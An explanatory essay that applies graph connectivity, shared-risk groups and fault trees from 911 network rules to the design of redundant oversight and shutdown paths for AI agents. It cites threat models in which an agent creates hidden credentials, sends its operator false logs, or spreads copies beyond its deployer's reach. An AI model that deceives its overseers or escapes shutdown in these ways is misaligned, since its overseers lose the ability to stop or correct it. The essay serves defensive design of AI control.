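By the 2020s, emergency calls were moving from dedicated telephone circuits to internet technology, and new companies were handling them en route. Some collect 911 calls from many telephone companies and pass them on together, and one of these has said it serves more than 30% of the US population. Others run routing equipment for several states at once. In describing this arrangement, the FCC cites its report on the multistate 911 outage of April 2014. The 2013 rules did not cover some of these companies, and several recent outages, some of which started with a single cut cable, began in the parts of the network they run.

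The order the FCC adopted on June 25, 2026, covers any company whose failure would impede the delivery of 911 calls in real time. It names the operators of emergency-service networks and their core routing and location services, along with location databases and format-conversion gateways that serve two or more telephone companies. It adds companies that gather 911 traffic from two or more others, links between emergency networks in different states, and large interstate carriers that carry 911 calls mixed with other traffic. Government bodies remain exempt, as do telephone companies that only originate calls and leave delivery to someone else.

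The FCC's new benchmark for physical diversity is looser than the old one, which still requires older circuits to have no single points of failure. The FCC had proposed the same requirement for internet-based networks. Companies objected that these networks choose routes automatically and split each call into packets, so nobody can trace every route in advance. Intrado, which provides 911 services, argued that packets on supposedly separate connections might still meet at one point without its knowledge, so it could not truthfully certify otherwise. The FCC accepted that eliminating every such point is not currently a design goal of typical networks. The final rule asks for automatic rerouting, load balancing and geographically distributed equipment, sufficient to "reasonably mitigate the risks of single points of failure".

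Automatic rerouting helps, but it cannot get around a failed component that every route passes through. The companies' objection also applies to any shutdown path that crosses the public internet, where a designer can buy connections from two providers without learning whether the connections share a cable. The FCC responded by holding companies responsible for facilities they lease. A company that cannot get the information it needs from a supplier must describe its efforts to obtain it.

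The backup-power benchmark is now an "operational integrity" benchmark. Internet-based routing and location equipment must have an uninterruptible power supply and switch automatically to a backup in a different area. The older exchanges must still have 24 hours of backup power, or 72 hours if they host a router that directs 911 calls. Companies that only transport or gather 911 traffic are exempt from this benchmark.

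Internet-based networks need geographically distributed monitoring systems that automatically detect disruptions and raise alarms. These systems must cover the routers and links that make the paths diverse, as well as the main facilities. This requirement addresses the problem of idle backups failing unnoticed, and it would be sensible to apply it to shutdown paths too.

Companies may still use alternatives that are "reasonably sufficient to mitigate the risk of failure". The FCC expects one of these to suit remote call centres where a second line would be too expensive. If such a centre goes offline, the network can send its calls to another centre, as North Carolina's did during Hurricane Helene in 2024. The caller needs a path to any call centre that can help, not two paths to the same one. This resembles the set version of Menger's theorem, in which a path may end at any sufficient stop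 point.

The FCC considered requiring 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year, but declined to set a numerical target. Many contracts already require this level, yet a commenter pointed out that networks under such contracts still had failures that lasted hours, and experts disagreed about how to calculate availability. A structural rule, such as requiring two separate routes, avoids that dispute but can miss important risks. NENA, the association for 911 professionals, called software defects the most common cause of failure in the new networks, and two separate routes help little if the same defect disables both. The FCC left software diversity to a future proceeding.

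The order also ends annual certification. Each company will instead certify once, within 18 months of a public notice, and then update its filing within 90 days of discovering a material change. It can report on its network by state rather than by call centre. State 911 authorities gain the right to request copies, but the FCC declined to require outside audits.

Dropping the yearly filings saves paperwork, and the FCC found them a poor source of timely information. The benchmark for older circuits still includes a yearly diversity audit, but the benchmark for internet paths omits it because the FCC regards such audits as suited to older networks. Companies must keep their certifications accurate at all times, but they have to update them only when they discover a change. The 2013 order had required yearly audits because companies could lose diversity without noticing.

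## How can an AI system's oversight and shutdown path be drawn as a graph?

Telephone companies can audit their 911 circuits because they keep records of their cables and equipment. A company that runs AI agents may have no comparable record of the paths a stop order would take, so it would have to draw those paths before it could check them.

In a hypothetical example, an insurer uses AI agents to process claims by reading documents, writing to customers and sending payments. One program, the orchestrator, divides the work among 40 sub-agents. These programs all run on racks of servers that the insurer leases from a cloud provider. The language model runs on its developer's servers, and the agents reach it over the internet.

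The insurer first has to decide what counts as a stop. Here, a stop means that no agent can reach the model or any account outside the racks. Under a weaker definition, such as "the orchestrator has halted", the insurer could declare success while 40 sub-agents went on sending payments.

### From the people to the power supply

The components become nodes. In roughly the order in which a command meets them, they are:

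- the people: two on-call engineers, and a duty manager who must approve any full stop
- the sign-in service, which checks who is giving the command
- the console, a web page with the stop buttons
- the cloud control interface, the provider's software for starting and stopping machines, changing permissions and blocking traffic
- the orchestrator
- the credentials, all of which sit in one vault, including the key to the model
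- the network connection between the racks and the internet
- the facility, where the provider's technicians can reach the racks
- the power supply, which includes batteries and generators as well as the grid

A link runs from one node to another if a command can pass from the first to the second. An engineer gets the duty manager's approval, signs in and opens the console. One button sends the orchestrator a halt command. Two others use the cloud control interface to revoke the credentials or block the network connection. The insurer's staff have no link to the facility or the power supply yet, because the insurer has made no arrangement with the technicians.

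Warnings travel in the opposite direction, so the drawing needs a second set of arrows. Computer security specialists record both sets in a data-flow diagram, which shows what data pass between parts of a system. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) includes one for human oversight in general. In it, the AI system sends operating data to the overseers, who send back interventions, including shutdown commands. The overseers also receive reports from users, guidelines from an advisory board and instructions from their superiors, and they exchange data with decision-support software.

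In that diagram, a single node represents all the overseers, and it has more connections than any other node. It would count as a single point of failure in a connectivity check whether it represented one person or a night shift of ten. Grouping the overseers is reasonable in a diagram meant to fit many organisations, but a shutdown graph needs a node for each person.

In the diagram, the overseers receive the operating data and pass it to their software. Ditz and colleagues treat a direct feed from the AI system to the software as equivalent, because it crosses no additional boundary between levels of privilege. This simplification matters more here than it did for them, because the two arrangements can differ a lot in connectivity. Overseers who see the AI system only through the software can't see it at all if the software fails, while overseers with their own feed lose only the software's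 advice.

### Intervention levels and the escalation ladder

The insurer's stop points are a few of the many possible ones. Feldgoise and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, group kill switches into levels, from hardware and buildings to software and communications. Each level has one or more owners and offers both narrow and broad actions. At the network level, someone could block a single internet address or cut the connections between many. At the infrastructure level, the target could be anything from one chip to an entire data centre.

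Each stop point on the graph needs two labels, one for its owner and one for what else would stop if it were used. The owner matters because the path has to run through whoever controls the mechanism. Sometimes the only available action stops more than intended. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

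Different incidents also need different stop points. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that a provider could stop someone misusing a commercial model by filtering internet addresses, restricting access to the model, blocking the harness or disconnecting chips. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may require several broad actions and more coordination. A company therefore needs a separate drawing for each kind of incident it wants to prepare for. The insurer's drawing covers agents that malfunction on its own racks.

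In their Brown University white paper, Colgan and colleagues arrange similar actions as an escalation ladder. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most costly action.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, deployer | The system conceals its activity, or nobody watches carefully enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect the network or revoke credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
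| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Compel others to disconnect the network | Internet carriers and exchanges, colocation operator | Many private parties must act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
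| 6 | Disconnect the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Drawn as a graph, the ladder has fewer than six separate chances to stop a system. Somebody normally has to notice a problem before anyone attempts the other five rungs. The developer appears on the first three rungs, so a developer that refuses to act for commercial or legal reasons weakens all of them. Colgan and colleagues also warn that people may not agree quickly enough that a system is out of control, which would delay every rung.

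Several reasons in the table involve things that would be missing from the graph: unknown credentials, copies on other companies' machines, and computers abroad. Removing nodes one at a time cannot reveal missing nodes, so an inventory of accounts and machines has to come first. Even then, a good result means only that no listed component is a single point of failure.

Menger's theorem helps explain a further difficulty with the last two rungs. A command needs only one working path to its stop point, but isolating a data centre means removing every path by which traffic or electricity reaches it. Data centre owners install spare supplies so that no single failure stops the servers. If the grid and a generator can each run the building alone, cutting only the grid connection won't stop the servers. With k separate supplies, someone working from outside must make at least k cuts, and each cut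 needs its own command path. The job is much easier close to the servers, where a technician may need to turn only one or two switches.

### Legal authority as a node

The duty manager's approval belongs in the graph, even though it involves no equipment, because a shutdown requires it and someone can withhold it. A contract that lets a customer order its servers turned off, or a court order that obliges a company to act, belongs there for the same reason. Authority should have a separate node from the person who holds it if either can be missing without the other. For example, a manager may be awake and willing to order a shutdown but have no right to do so under the contract.

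Responsibility for an agent often falls to several companies. Perez writes that the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop only part of a distributed system, so in the graph each is linked to only some of the stop points. Perez adds that even at one site, the permissions needed for a lasting halt may belong to different parties. These parties then lie in series on the same path, and any of them can block the stop by doing nothing.

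Links in the graph can disappear quickly, as a scenario from Colgan and colleagues shows. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations, and runs the resulting agent at a colocation data centre, a building that rents space to many companies. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no operational control over the agent or its hardware, so the developer appears in the graph with no link to any stop point. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and creates more credentials for itself, so nobody has a complete list of credentials to revoke. The firm could still order a shutdown but sees no reason to, because the agent supplies it with false logs.

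That leaves the operator of the data centre. If it refused to act, a court could order it to, but this would take time and add a court to the path. Colgan and colleagues conclude that when private companies do not act voluntarily, the realistic way to shut off power in the United States is through the courts. They think cutting power from the grid is at best a weak backstop, and that neither federal nor state officials could legally do it quickly.

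Missing authority differs somewhat from a broken console, because a technician without permission can still turn the switch. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that people might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilisation-wide emergency. But they are concerned with a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, where a cautious employee would probably wait for permission. It seems right to treat missing authority as a failure in incidents of that size.

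### Checking the insurer's graph

The insurer can now remove each component in turn, and at first finds three single points of failure: the duty manager's approval, the sign-in service and the console. If the cloud control interface fails, the console can still halt the orchestrator.

But halting the orchestrator does not meet the insurer's definition of a stop, because the sub-agents may continue without it. Once the insurer excludes the orchestrator as a stop point, the cloud control interface becomes the fourth single point of failure. The graph then has two engineers at one end and two adequate stop points, the credentials and the network connection, at the other. Every route from an engineer to a stop point passes through the same four components. Hiring a third engineer or adding another button to the console would not change this.

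Suppose the insurer adds one channel, a telephone line to the provider's technicians, who can switch off the racks. The switches are between the servers and the backup batteries and generators, so backup power cannot keep the racks running. The new route avoids the sign-in service, the console and the cloud control interface. But the technicians have instructions to act only on the duty manager's order, so the duty manager's approval remains a single point of failure.

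To fix that, the insurer has to change both its contract with the provider and its own rules so that either engineer can order the racks off in an emergency. Adding equipment will not help. The table shows whether someone can still stop the agents after each loss.

| Component lost | Original design | With the telephone line | With the line and the new authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
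| Duty manager's approval | No | No | Yes |
| Sign-in service | No | Yes | Yes |
| Console | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud control interface | No | Yes | Yes |
| Credential revocation or network block | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Telephone line, technician or rack switches | Not present | Yes | Yes |

The final design contains two node-disjoint paths. One engineer can reach the network block through the duty manager, sign-in service, console and cloud control interface, while the other can telephone a technician who turns off the racks. Both paths depend on the same cloud provider, but the drawing doesn't show this because the provider has no node.

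The repair also depends on the type of hosting. In a large public cloud, many customers share each machine, so a technician could not switch off just one customer. The insurer might instead ask the model's developer to suspend the insurer's account. That would prevent the agents from calling the model, but payments already queued could still go out, so the suspension would not count as a full stop under the insurer's definition.

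### Reaching every copy

So far all the agents have been in one place, but many AI systems run as several copies. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that stopping one copy ends the wider activity only if the others depend on it or people can interrupt them too.

Each additional copy of an AI system makes a full shutdown harder, which makes ordinary connectivity a misleading measure. The usual check treats any one stop point as enough. If a designer treats copies the same way, each additional copy gives the search another way to succeed, and the number of disjoint paths may rise.

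The remedy is to check each copy separately. For copy i, let kᵢ be the maximum number of node-disjoint paths from the authorised people to the stop points that would halt that copy. The result for the whole system is the smallest of these numbers:

k = min(k₁, k₂, …, kₙ)

The minimum is the right choice because a full stop fails if even one copy keeps running. If 39 copies each have three separate routes and the fortieth has only one, a single failure can leave that copy running.

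Suppose the insurer sets up a reserve system with a second cloud provider, to keep paying claims if the main racks fail. The console can stop the reserve through the second provider's control interface, but the insurer has no arrangement with the technicians there. The main system still scores two, but the reserve scores one, so the insurer's overall score falls back to one. If the reserve starts automatically when the main racks stop responding, an engineer who has those racks switched off may also start the reserve. The insurer needs a telephone number and a contract clause for the second provider's technicians too, and the stop procedure has to cover both sites.

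Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that redundancy can preserve essential services during a shutdown, but extra copies of the hazardous process can make it harder to interrupt. Perez notes that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent. The graph needs a separate endpoint for each task or instruction that could still cause harm.

The more copies of an agent are running, the less likely a stop command is to reach them all. Suppose the command goes to 40 agents, and each delivery fails 1% of the time, independently of the others. All 40 stop in only about 67% of attempts, since 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67. With two independent routes to every agent, the figure rises to about 99.6%.

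If a command is sent only to an orchestrator, which relays it to the sub-agents, every route to every sub-agent passes through the orchestrator. This arrangement is a tree, like the cheapest telephone network, and has no spare routes. Even if a company built ten separate paths to the orchestrator, the orchestrator would remain a single point of failure for all 40 sub-agents. If sub-agents create their own sub-agents, each one that relays the command becomes a single point of failure for everything below it.

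Relayed shutdown is still useful because an orchestrator can let sub-agents finish or undo half-completed work, but it should not be the only route. The insurer's credential vault and network block can halt all the sub-agents even if the orchestrator doesn't respond. Time limits on orphaned agents would also stop them if the orchestrator failed.

Copies that belong to different organisations are a harder problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three situations. One organisation may govern every agent and be able to reach them all, several organisations may share an environment under agreed rules, or agents may operate on public infrastructure with no central authority. A company can draw the whole graph and repair it alone only in the first situation. In the second, no single organisation can reach every agent, so the missing links include agreements between organisations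 as well as network connections. In the third, perhaps nobody knows how many endpoints there are.

Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the places where a copy could run are more numerous, smaller and less visible. They also say that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. If an agent can start running elsewhere before people detect it and order a shutdown, switching off its current machines is unlikely to stop it. The every-copy check assumes a fixed list of copies, which such an agent doesn't have.

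### Watching and commanding form a loop

A person who stops an AI system has to receive a warning and then send a command. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a single overseer's ability to intervene depends on understanding that action is necessary and having the control to carry it out. They also note that organisations often divide oversight among several people. In their example of an AI tool that reads brain scans, senior radiologists audit its diagnoses while clinical safety officers watch for gradual changes in its performance.

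When people share the work in this way, an organisation can have two good routes for warnings and two good routes for commands and still fail after one loss. Imagine two overseers, H1 and H2. H1 receives alerts through a paging service, x, and stops the agents from a console, v. H2 watches the agents on the same console and can telephone a technician over a line, y. The routes are:

- for warnings, AI→v→H2 and AI→x→H1
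- for commands, H1→v→stop and H2→y→stop

The two warning routes share no components between the AI system and the overseers, and the two command routes share none at all. A designer who checked each direction separately would find two disjoint paths in each.

Suppose the console now fails. H1 still receives the page but can't send a command. H2 can still reach the technician but no longer sees that anything is wrong, and H1 has no way to alert H2. Any other component in the example can fail without causing this problem. If the paging service goes down, for instance, H2 can still both watch and act.

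Checking each direction separately misses the problem because the surviving warning path may end with one person while the surviving command path has to start with another. Joining both sets of arrows into one graph and looking for paths from the AI system to the stop point also fails, because that graph contains the path AI→v→stop, which includes no human. Drawing the console twice, once for watching and once for commanding, avoids this but brings the count back to two, even though both nodes represent the same machine.

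Deletion still works if the designer removes one component at a time from both the warning graph and the command graph. After each removal, the designer finds everyone who can still receive a warning, adds anyone they can alert, and checks whether at least one of these people can still send a command.

Adding a link between H1 and H2, such as a direct telephone line, fixes the problem in the example. If the console fails, the warning can still go from the AI system through the paging service to H1, who calls H2, who calls the technician. The link must not depend on the console, so a chat window inside the console would not work. H2 must also have permission to act on H1's word without first seeing the evidence, which is on the failed console.

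Railways have long depended on a link of this kind. A passenger may be the first to see a danger, but, as Perez explains, the alarm has to reach the driver and controllers have to account for the other trains.

Another repair, which needs no new equipment, is to give H1 the line to the technician and have H2 use the console for commands as well as for watching. Each of them then has a complete loop. H1 depends on the paging service and the telephone line, H2 depends only on the console, and no single failure stops both. The original design failed because it gave each person half of one loop and half of the other, which a company might do to avoid making anyone rely on one system.

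### When a fault tree is the better drawing

Engineers use another standard diagram, the fault tree, when success depends on a combination of conditions. It starts from an unwanted event and works down to the component failures that could cause it. An OR gate joins causes that can each produce the event alone, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together.

For the two overseers in their original arrangement, the unwanted event is that nobody stops the agents. It occurs if H1's loop fails AND H2's loop fails. H1's loop fails if x, H1 OR v fails, and H2's fails if v, H2 OR y fails. Working through the combinations gives five minimal causes:

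- v alone
- x and H2
- x and y
- H1 and H2
- H1 and y

The console appears in both branches of the tree, which is not a problem because both entries refer to the same event. The tree also makes it easy to assign probabilities to its events. If each component is out of order 1% of the time, independently of the others, oversight fails about 1.04% of the time. Adding a two-way telephone line between the overseers that is also out of order 1% of the time reduces this to about 0.08%.

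Some rules do not fit a path graph. Suppose a stop needs approval from any two of three managers. For each pair, a path must run from the start through one manager to the other and then to the end, so one has a link from the start and the other has a link to the end. No manager can have both links, because that manager could then order a stop alone. With three managers, at least two must therefore have the same kind of link, and that pair cannot complete a path. Drawing one manager twice avoids this problem, but a count of disjoint paths then treats one person as two.

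A fault tree can also include components that prevent a stop by working properly. For example, if a utility cuts the grid connection, a working backup generator keeps the servers running, but they would have stopped if the generator had been broken. A reserve system that starts automatically has the same effect. A fault tree can list "generator starts" among the causes of a failed stop. In a connectivity check, a component's failure can never help, because removing a node from a graph never creates a path.

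The graph is still the better starting point, because a company can redraw it whenever its network changes and have a computer search for missing routes. A fault tree covers only one unwanted event, and the analyst has to think of its causes. The insurer could use the graph to check the routes to each copy, then build a fault tree for the event that at least one copy keeps running. That tree would include the generators, the reserve system and the two overseers.

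## What happens when separate paths depend on the same thing?

The insurer's repaired design has two node-disjoint paths. One engineer can block the network from the console, and the other can telephone a technician who switches off the racks. But suppose both engineers work in an office where the telephones use the same internet connection as the computers. If that connection fails, neither engineer can stop the agents. The drawing doesn't show this dependency because it has no node for the connection.

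Telephone engineers know this problem from layered networks. A company plans a logical network, a map of direct links between cities, then runs each link through one or more physical fibres. Two links that look separate on the map may use different wavelengths in one fibre, so a single cut removes both. Stop buttons have layers too, and two consoles with different code and screens may run on one cloud account. If the provider closes that account over an unpaid bill, both consoles go offline.

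### Shared-risk groups

The IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, calls a set of links a shared risk link group if they share a resource whose failure can affect all of them. An early Internet draft by Papadimitriou covers logical resources as well as physical ones. People, programs and accounts can form shared-risk groups too. A group's cause is the thing that all its members depend on.

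Some causes that could disable two stop channels at once are easy to name.

| Cause | How both channels could fail |
|---|---|
| Sign-in service | Both consoles reject every login |
| Name lookup | Computers cannot turn the consoles' names into network addresses |
| Software version | Both control programs contain the same faulty library |
| Vendor | The company that runs both services suspends the customer's account |
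| Power feed | The console's server and the office telephone exchange are on one circuit |

A person who operates both channels is another such cause.

According to Juniper Networks' *SRLG Overview*, routers identify each group by a 32-bit number, a link can belong to several groups, and a path belongs to all the groups of its links. Two paths share a known risk if they have a group number in common.

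Adding a shared cause of failure to the drawing as a node works if every command passes through it, as with a sign-in service, but commands do not pass through a power feed. Suppose two channels each need a power feed, p, and a name lookup service, n, and someone draws them as s→p→n→t and s→n→p→t, since the order seems not to matter. The drawing now also contains the paths s→p→t and s→n→t, which share no nodes between their ends, so the check from Menger's theorem gives two. But neither path is a real channel, and losing either p or n disables both real channels. Labelling the components that depend on p, instead of putting p on a route, avoids this mistake.

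### One disjoint path and a smallest cut of two

With shared-risk groups, the two numbers in Menger's theorem can differ. Imagine a company with three ways to stop an agent:

- Channel 1 is a web console that an engineer can open from home. It depends on the sign-in service (a) and name lookup (b).
- Channel 2 is an emergency script on an office computer. It has its own key, so it needs no login, but it depends on name lookup (b) and the office power feed (c).
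- Channel 3 is an office terminal that reaches the racks by a fixed numerical address. It depends on the sign-in service (a) and the office power feed (c).

Any two of these channels share a dependency, so no two are disjoint. Yet no single failure prevents a stop. If the sign-in service fails, the script still works. If name lookup fails, the terminal still works, and if the office loses power, an engineer at home can use the console. Disabling all three channels requires the loss of two dependencies, so the smallest cut is two even though the maximum number of disjoint channels is one.

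A designer who insisted on disjoint channels would reject this arrangement, although it satisfies the rule that somebody can still stop the system after any one loss. It can also be more reliable than disjoint channels. If each cause is out of order 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three channels are down together about 0.03% of the time. Two disjoint channels, each depending on two causes of its own, would both be down about 0.04% of the time.

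The easy half of Menger's theorem still holds: if k channels have no causes in common, k−1 losses cannot disable them all. The converse, that k such channels exist whenever no k−1 losses can disable every channel, fails because its proof builds new paths from pieces of old ones. The flow method relies on two paths that meet at a node being able to swap their remaining segments there. Channels that share a power feed but no node have no point at which to make that swap.

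The maximum number of disjoint channels and the size of the smallest cut can differ by much more than one. Suppose there are five causes and a separate channel for each set of three, for a total of ten channels. Any two channels share a cause, because two disjoint sets of three would need six causes. But if any two causes fail, the channel that depends on the other three still works, so the smallest cut is three. In general, with 2k−1 causes and a channel for each set of k, the maximum number of disjoint channels is one and the smallest cut is k.

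In *Cross-layer survivability in WDM-based networks*, Lee and Modiano (2009) reported that the equality of maximum flow and minimum cut, from which Menger's theorem follows, no longer holds in layered networks. In *Survivable Paths in Multilayer Networks*, Parandehgheibi, Lee and Modiano (2013) give an example with the same structure as the three stop channels: three logical paths join the same two nodes, and each pair of paths shares a fibre, but at least one path survives any single fibre cut. They call such a collection a survivable path set and propose looking for one when no disjoint pair of paths exists.

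This kind of sharing is safe only when one working channel is enough. Lee, Lee and Modiano (2013), in *Maximizing Reliability in WDM Networks through Lightpath Routing*, consider three nodes joined in a triangle by three logical links. All three nodes can communicate only if at least two links work. In one layout, every pair of links shares a fibre, so a single cut removes two links and isolates a node. If each fibre is out 1% of the time, their formulas imply that this layout fails about 3% of the time, and a layout with separate fibres about 0.12%. The shared layout is more reliable only when fibres are out more than about 63% of the time, because it uses three fibres instead of six.

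A stop that needs two working channels has the same weakness. For example, a company might require two managers to confirm a shutdown through different channels. With the console, the script and the terminal above, any single loss would leave only one channel working, and the managers could not complete the confirmation.

### Why the cheapest design is hard to find

Parandehgheibi and colleagues proved that finding the fewest paths that together survive any single fibre cut is NP-hard. Their proof uses the set cover problem, which involves choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item. The items are the fibres, and each path corresponds to the set of fibres it does not use. A collection of paths survives any single cut if these sets together contain every fibre, because some path then avoids whichever fibre fails. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can even guarantee an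 answer within a constant factor of the smallest.

Finding the survivable set that uses the fewest fibres is also NP-hard. Zhou and Lin (2017) note in *Survivable Probability of Network Slicing with Random Physical Link Failure* that designing a layered network to survive any single physical failure is NP-complete when the company can choose which fibres each logical link runs through. They add that for some networks no such design exists.

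The problem is more manageable when each path is short. Parandehgheibi and colleagues show that if each path uses at most K fibres, a survivable set never needs more than K+1 paths, if one exists. The set can start with any path. For each fibre in that path, some other path must avoid it, or no path would survive the loss of that fibre. Adding one such path for each fibre gives at most K+1 paths. The console, the script and the terminal reach this limit, since each depends on two causes and the company needs all three.

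If no fibre carries more than W of the available paths, any W+1 of them form a survivable set, because cutting one fibre removes at most W. Stop channels can be tested the same way, without a search. If no single cause can disable more than three channels, any four will satisfy the rule.

A greedy method finds a good set without trying every combination:

1. Choose the path that uses the fewest fibres, and list those fibres.
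2. Add the path that avoids the most fibres on the list, and cross those fibres off.
3. Repeat the second step until the list is empty.

When each path uses at most K fibres, this method also needs at most K+1 paths, and the number it chooses is within a factor proportional to log K of the minimum.

Parandehgheibi and colleagues tested several methods for finding a survivable set of paths, using a map of the US fibre backbone with randomly generated logical networks on top. The exact method needed 2.007 paths on average and the simple greedy method 2.22. A survivable set has at least two paths, so an average of 2.007 means that fewer than 1% of cases needed more than two. A well-connected backbone therefore nearly always contains a disjoint pair. Stop channels probably overlap more often, because a company tends to buy many services from a few suppliers.

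Researchers are still speeding up the search for disjoint pairs. *Cost-driven prunings for iterative solving of constrained routing problem with SRLG-disjoint protection* (Mosharev, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Huawei for finding the lowest-cost pair of paths with no shared-risk group in common. The method repeatedly updates cost limits and discards paths that cannot be part of that pair. Within a set time limit, it finds usable pairs for more connections than leading methods that exclude conflicting links. But any method that looks only for disjoint pairs would find no pair in the three-channel example.

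A company planning its stop channels is unlikely to run into these limits. Ten possible channels give only 1,023 combinations, and a computer can check every one.

### Removing each cause in turn

Checking an existing design is much easier than finding the cheapest one. The company lists the known causes and marks every component that depends on each. For each cause, it then deletes components as before, but removes all the marked ones at once, and looks for a remaining path from an authorised person to a sufficient stop point. This takes one search per cause, so a list of three hundred causes requires only three hundred searches.

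This check also covers ordinary components, since each can be treated as a cause that disables only itself. When components share causes, counting disjoint paths is unreliable, but it is still reliable to delete everything a cause disables and check whether a path remains.

The insurer has three channels: revoking credentials from the console, blocking the network from the console, and telephoning a technician. When its staff check what each channel depends on, they find that the office telephones need name lookup as well as the internet connection. They also find that the cloud provider's control interface and its technicians use the same set of customer records to confirm who is giving an order. The table shows which channels work after each loss.

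| Cause removed | Revoke credentials | Block network | Telephone technician | Is a stop possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in service | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Working version of the console software | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Power feed to the credential vault | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Name lookup | No | No | No | No |
| Office internet connection | No | No | No | No |
| Provider's customer records | No | No | No | No |

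The design that passed the check on nodes fails this one three times, but the repairs are cheap. A mobile phone with the technicians' number stored on it works without name lookup or the office connection. To avoid relying on the customer records, the insurer and the provider could agree on a code word and keep it on paper at the facility.

The insurer should then repeat the whole check, because a repair can add new dependencies. If the mobile phone unlocks only after contacting the company's sign-in service, losing that service disables all three channels, and the top row of the table changes from yes to no.

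In *Robustness Analysis of Australia's Internet Using a Multilayer Network Model*, Lang, Roughan and Ye (2026) ran this kind of check on a whole country. They mapped the long-distance links of six Australian internet providers, which can pass traffic to one another at exchange points in the eight capital cities. They identified 51 shared-risk groups, most of them stretches of road or undersea cables, and removed each in turn. Nine of these removals affected all six providers.

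Removing any single group left every city in the model connected. Two of these removals, both on the route from Melbourne to Hobart, the capital of Tasmania, split at least one provider's network, but the cities stayed connected through other providers' links. Lang and colleagues then removed each of the 1,275 pairs of groups. Of these removals, 96 split at least one provider's network without splitting the country, and only 15 cut off a city or region completely. Hobart was cut off in six of those 15.

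The result suggests that several providers can give real protection even when they share many routes, as long as traffic can move between them. The model may overstate this protection because it ignores commercial routing rules, so some surviving paths may be physically possible but unusable. Counting a stop channel that works technically but lacks legal authority would overstate protection in the same way.

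Checking pairs of causes takes more work than checking single causes but is still practical. Three hundred causes form 44,850 pairs. Finding the smallest cut, whatever its size, is harder because the number of combinations grows so quickly. Lee and colleagues cite a proof that finding the smallest set of fibres whose failure splits a logical network is NP-hard, and that even approximating it closely is hard.

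Mathematicians study a related question called the label cut problem, in which each link in a network has a label and removing a label removes every link that has it. *The Landscape of Minimum Label Cut (Hedge Connectivity) Problem* (2019) lists several cases in which a fast method can find the fewest labels whose removal splits a whole network, such as when each label appears on only a few links. This doesn't affect the design rule, which requires only that the smallest cut be larger than one.

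### Causes missing from the list

Nobody can remove a cause that is not on the list. If the insurer had never asked how its telephones worked, the table would have had no row for the office internet connection, and the insurer's staff would have had no reason to suspect that a row was missing.

The list can also include a cause but omit some of what depends on it. In the three-channel example, the terminal reaches the racks by a fixed numerical address, but it may have been set up to find the sign-in service by name. All three channels would then depend on name lookup, and its failure would prevent a stop. The company's check would still pass, because the list omits the terminal's dependence on name lookup.

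Switching off name lookup during a drill would expose this mistake, so a drill is a better test than a table for causes the company knows about. It helps less with unknown causes, because people can switch off only what they have thought of.

Network operators can partly automate the search for shared dependencies within their own equipment. When routers join several links into one long path, other parts of the network may treat the path as a single link, which hides what lies beneath it. *RSVP-TE Extensions for Collecting Shared Risk Link Group (SRLG) Information* (Zhang, Gonzalez de Dios and colleagues, 2017), a proposed internet standard, lets the routers automatically collect the group numbers along the path and attach them to the new link. This saves work and prevents copying errors, but somebody still has to record each group first. For stop channels, a company would have to ask each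 supplier what its service depends on, and then ask that supplier's suppliers.

Outsiders usually have to infer the groups. Lang and colleagues had no records of the actual cables, so they compared the providers' published maps with maps of roads, railways and undersea cables. They assumed that all fibres along one road share a corridor, and that damage to any section of a link disables the whole link. When a route was unclear, they made two lists, one that placed the link in an existing group and one that gave it a group of its own. Both lists gave largely the same results.

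A company could handle doubtful dependencies in the same way, by running the check once with all of them counted as shared and again with all of them counted as separate. If the design passes both times, resolving the doubts would not change the result. If it passes only when they are counted as separate, the company knows which dependencies to investigate.

Sahoo and Acharya (2026), in *Disjoint in Name Only*, asked how much shared risk can be detected from public data alone. They tested three warning signs and measured how often each also appeared where a shared risk was less likely. Without this comparison, a sign that appears everywhere might seem to work well.

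Two network operators may share a dependency if they list many of the same buildings in a public directory. Sahoo and Acharya divided the number of buildings that both operators list by the number that at least one lists, and counted 20% or more as a warning. Only 15 of 976 pairs of operators from different regions reached that level. Overlap averaged 9.4% for operators in the same region and 2.4% for operators in different regions. One data centre campus in Marseille housed 18 of the 47 operators they studied, which make up 153 pairs. A company that buys its main and backup connections from two local operators should therefore expect some overlap, and a fire in one building might cut both connections.

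Sahoo and Acharya counted two undersea cables as sharing a risk if they come ashore within 25 kilometres of each other. Between 31% and 100% of cable pairs on the same intercontinental route met this test, depending on the route. The test picked out ten of the eleven pairs with documented damage from the same event in 2024. It also flagged about 10% of pairs on different routes, though some of those do share a landing area.

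Every list of causes requires a judgement about how large a cause to consider, such as the choice of 25 kilometres here. Almost no design would pass if the list included the loss of a whole country's electricity, but a list limited to single cables would leave out floods. When Sahoo and Acharya repeated their calculation with 10 and 50 kilometres, no route's figure changed by more than 20 percentage points.

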